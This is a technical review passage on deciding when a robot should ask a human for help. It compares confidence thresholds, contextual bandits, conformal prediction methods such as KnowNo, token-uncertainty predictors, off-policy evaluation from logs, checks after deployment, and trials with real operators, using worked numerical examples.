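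On one data set, the classifier was wrong in 36.5% of all cases and in 19.9% of the tenth where it was most confident. If the penalty is 5 for an error and 1 for a deferral, the average penalty is 1.83 for acting on every case, 0.9995 for acting on only the most confident tenth and deferring the rest, and 1 for always deferring. Although the error rate is nearly halved in the most confident tenth, using the confidence score lowers the average penalty by only 0.0005 compared with always deferring. If the penalty for an error is only 2, acting on every case averages 0.73, which is lower than either alternative.

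A threshold tuned this way is the next baseline. Gaus and colleagues found that the threshold's position mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty score. When they matched how often the robot acted, seven scores led to the same decision in about 98% of cases or more. In a simple navigation simulation, moving the threshold to allow more autonomy raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%. The scores were also unreliable at ranking errors until the classifier's accuracy reached about 33% to 70%, depending on the data set.

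In a fair test, the threshold is tuned as carefully as the bandit, on data not used in the final test. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* used a grid search to set its baseline's threshold, with episodes from maps left out of the final test.

Another baseline is a fixed period of human control followed by autonomy. The "operator first" rule of Rigter and colleagues works this way, and it matched their best bandit in simulated navigation. Testers should try several lengths for this period and choose one using runs separate from the final comparison. When they compare total costs, they should count both the operator's demonstrations during this period and the bandit's failures while exploring.

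Comparing the bandit with a policy that defers at random, but equally often, shows whether the bandit picks the right moments. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on simulated robot arms. One robot succeeded in 62.8% of tasks without help. When a separately trained expert program took over at random in 49% of steps, success rose only to 65.5%. The same amount of help at the steps where the robot predicted large errors raised success to 72.0%. On one group of tasks, success was slightly lower with random help than with none.

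### Asking when calibrated uncertainty is high

The main alternative to a bandit is to calibrate the robot's uncertainty on labelled examples and have it ask for help whenever that uncertainty is high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

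The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers.

1. People label the correct option in N example situations.
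2. For each example, the system computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. A high score means the model nearly missed it.
3. The system sorts the scores and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the designer will accept. This score is the cut-off q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
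5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If there are 99 examples and the designer accepts a 15% error rate, the cut-off is the 85th-lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If it assigns 0.55 to the metal bowl and 0.30 to the plastic one, it keeps both and asks the operator. If it assigns 0.85 to the plastic bowl, no other option can reach 0.2, so it acts.

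The set will then contain the correct option at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. A poor model makes the robot ask more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter version, in which the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling took between an hour and a half and four hours.

The guarantee about the prediction set extends to the task only if the person answers correctly, the robot's description of the scene is complete, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. New situations must also come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption is less plausible when one step leads to the next. KnowNo handles such tasks by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but moving the robot to a different kitchen would still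 violate the assumption.

In a food-sorting trial with a real arm and a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method with similar success. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby.

### Guarantees and the price of a question

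KnowNo is designed to keep the list of options short, but it does not account for the burden of asking a question, so the robot asks just as often whether an answer takes a second or an hour. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of requests to future work. A designer can try several values of ε on separate data and keep the one that best balances the burden of questions against the harm from mistakes, but then that balance, rather than the guarantee, determines the policy.

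*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates a robot that has failed and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. The penalty for a wrong repair is 10 higher than for a correct one, the penalty for asking is 3, and the person's answer is right 80% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking is 10, it should never ask.

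Pathak and Krishna tested six open AI models, and none adjusted to the price. Three asked every time, even as it rose from 1 to 10. The models' stated confidence did not help, because one model gave 50 out of 100 for every grasping failure and another gave 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should be based on measured accuracy and stated prices. In one version of their household assistant, He and colleagues also use prices, training it with one penalty for questions and another for errors it made without asking.

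Successors to KnowNo have mostly dealt with its other assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its system predicts the results of ten possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If several results fit the instruction, the robot asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control. In a cup-moving task on a real arm, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. Each question counted as one step of intervention, which implicitly treats answering a question as equal to controlling the robot for one step. The comparison leaves out the effort of watching, so it probably understates the system's benefit.

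Liu and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks by running the robot at each of several thresholds. They keep the thresholds with few enough failures to certify the target failure rate, then choose the one at which the robot asks the expert for help least often. Suppose a designer wants a failure rate of at most 20%, tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and accepts a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds that rate. A threshold passes only if the robot fails at most 10 of its 100 tasks. Each threshold needs its own runs, 1,000 in total, because changing the threshold changes the situations the robot encounters. The robot also learns from the expert's corrections, and each update requires a new round of calibration. Repeating the runs is practical in simulation, but on a real robot someone would have to reset the scene every time.

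The guarantee in Singh and colleagues' method added little over a plain threshold. The method reduced unsafe movements from 8.6% to 3.1% of those carried out, while a threshold they tuned on held-out data reduced them to 3.4%. The paper states its 5% limit as a share of the movements the robot carries out, but the calibration formula limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions. If the robot acts on 80% of decisions, a limit of 5% of all decisions allows 6.25% of its movements to be unsafe. Unsafe movements stayed within the stated limit in 86% of repeated random splits of the data.

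A policy can also meet a limit overall but break it on a particular task. With a single threshold for all tasks, the limit held in only 71% of splits for the worst task, which involved ketchup. Using a separate threshold for each task raised the lowest task's figure to 93%, but each task then needs at least 19 calibration examples.

### Uncertainty inside the robot's model

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Some of these models produce each movement as a series of *tokens*, small units that the model picks one at a time based on a probability for each possible token. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the choice is uncertain.

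*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small network to predict whether the robot needs help, using four such uncertainty measures for every token. One version learned from expert labels for every step, and another only from whether each episode succeeded. The paper compared both with conformal thresholds designed to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. The table shows results on familiar tasks, judged against the expert labels.

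| Method | Share of needed requests it made | Share of its requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 78% | 80% |
| Network trained on episode results | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal threshold (entropy, step labels) | 82% | 32% |

The conformal threshold met its target, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. For every 100 steps where the robot needed help, the threshold made about 250 requests and missed 18 of those steps. The network trained on step labels made about 100 requests and missed 22. The conformal threshold would therefore be better only if missing a step were more than 40 times as bad as making a request. The network trained on episode results rarely made unnecessary requests but missed four-fifths of the steps where the robot needed help.

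Labelling steps takes time because an expert has to judge whether each movement helps the task. When Karli and colleagues moved objects or added new ones, all the methods got worse, and the conformal guarantee no longer applied. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports that token measures mainly capture the model's own uncertainty, not noise in the environment. A robot that can't tell a wet floor from a dry one may therefore slip even when its token measures show low uncertainty.

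| Approach | What it guarantees | What it needs | Does it count the cost of asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A chosen success rate, if people answer correctly and the robot can carry out the plan | 400 labelled situations from the same mix as later ones | No, it limits the options shown |
| Yuan and colleagues | The correct options stay in the set at a chosen rate | 80 labelled scenarios and a model that predicts the results of movements | Only in the evaluation, where a question counts as one step |
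| Liu and colleagues | A task-failure rate below a chosen limit, with high probability | Test runs at every threshold, repeated after each update | It minimises requests but sets no price |
| Karli and colleagues | Nothing | Labels for steps or episodes, and access to token probabilities | No |
| Contextual bandit | Low average regret in the long run, if its model of rewards is right | Prices, feedback during operation and room for failed experiments | Yes |

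A bandit can use a calibrated uncertainty score as part of its context and learn how well the score predicts failure in each kind of situation.

### Evaluating a policy from logs

A designer can test a new policy on recorded episodes before it controls a robot. But feedback is one-sided, so if the old policy always deferred at narrow doors, the designer cannot calculate from those episodes how well the robot would have driven through them.

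A few solo attempts may not be enough to tell whether the robot succeeds often enough to act alone. Suppose that in 100 similar episodes the robot acted alone 10 times and succeeded 6 times. Its estimated chance of success is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15. A rough 95% range runs from 0.3 to 0.9, which includes the break-even probability of 0.8. A robot that truly succeeds 80% of the time would succeed 6 times or fewer in about 12% of such samples. The 90 episodes that the operator handled help to estimate the operator's success rate, but not the robot's. If the estimate stayed at 0.6, it would take about 24 solo attempts for the 95% range to exclude 0.8.

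The attempts may also come mostly from easy cases. Reweighting corrects this if the log records the probability with which the robot made each choice. The estimated average reward of a new policy is

(1/n) × the sum of rᵢ/pᵢ over episodes where the new policy would make the recorded choice.

Here n is the number of episodes in the log, rᵢ is the reward in episode i, and pᵢ is the recorded probability of the choice. Suppose a log covers 100 easy and 100 hard doors. The old policy acted alone with a probability of 0.5 at easy doors and 0.1 at hard ones. The robot passed 45 of the 50 easy doors it tried and 4 of the 10 hard ones. Its raw success rate of 49 out of 60, or 82%, probably overstates how well it would do if it worked alone at every door. Reweighting gives an estimated 45/0.5 + 4/0.1 = 130 successes in 200 episodes, or 65%.

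The correction makes the estimate noisier. Each success at a hard door counts ten times, so one more success there would raise the result by five percentage points. The method also fails if a choice had no chance of happening. LinUCB always picks the arm with the highest total, so the chosen arm has probability 1 and the other 0. A designer who wants to reuse the log can have the robot choose at random in, say, a tenth of the episodes where both options are safe. The robot should record the context, choice, probability, result and software version each time.

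Logs are much less useful when one decision affects the next. Testing a policy that makes 20 linked choices requires multiplying 20 probabilities. If the old policy chose each option half the time, only about one recording in a million would match the new policy on all 20 choices.

### Checks after deployment

A policy that passed its tests can become outdated when the robot, its tasks or its operators change. Worn wheels lower the robot's chance of success, a new building changes the mix of doors, and a new shift of operators may answer more slowly. A designer can track these changes separately by measuring how often the robot succeeds alone in each type of situation, how often each type occurs, and how often and how well operators respond.

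A simple alarm that goes off at 10 or more failures in 50 solo attempts can catch some drops in a robot's success rate. If the robot normally succeeds in 90% of its solo attempts, the alarm has only about a 2.5% chance of going off in 50 attempts. If solo success drops to 80%, the chance rises to about 56% over the next 50 attempts.

Uncertainty scores detect some changes better than others. When Gaus and colleagues removed half the frames from recordings, the predictions their threshold selected were still mostly correct on two of the three data sets. But the scores were barely better than chance at detecting activities the classifier had never learned. A robot using such scores may therefore detect a dirty camera but remain confident about an unfamiliar kind of door.

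A falling request rate can mean that the robot has become more competent or that it has become overconfident. Suppose that out of every 100 doors, the robot used to handle 60 easy ones alone, with 95% success, and now also attempts 20 harder ones. If it gets through 85% of the harder doors, its overall solo success rate drops to 92.5%, even though it was right to attempt them. If it gets through only 60% of them, the overall rate is still 86%, which is above the break-even probability, but it should have asked for help at the harder doors. Telling these cases apart requires a separate success rate for each type of door.

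The learner should not be able to change or override the list of places where the robot may never act alone, the maximum speed and force, the emergency stop, or the fallback when nobody answers. A limit on help requests should never block a hazard warning. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), separates formal guarantees from statistical support and from rules that have merely worked in tests. Conformal prediction provides only statistical support, so it can't replace fixed limits.

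### A trial with real operators

Simulated operators who respond at once make asking for help look better than it is. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* uses such operators, and the researchers warn that real people may delay or ignore an alert. Waiting for an answer makes a request less worthwhile, as waiting in a queue does, so a threshold tuned on instant answers makes the robot ask too often.

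Scripted answers are also unusually easy to understand. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the scripted person normally named the cause in the robot's terms. When they rephrased the answers as ordinary remarks, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Two other models did about as well as before.

Long trials are rare, even though fatigue, growing trust and habits of ignoring alerts may take days to appear. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only 11 observed people for more than one episode and only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person.

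A designer can first run the new policy alongside the old one, recording its choices without acting on them. This shows how many requests to expect, but not how those choices would have turned out. The designer can then run a proper trial, randomly assigning the bandit or the best simple rule to comparable shifts while operators also do their usual other work. The trial has to be large because reliably detecting a drop in the failure rate from 15% to 10% takes about 700 episodes with each policy, even if episode outcomes are independent, and more if each operator's episodes tend to turn out alike.
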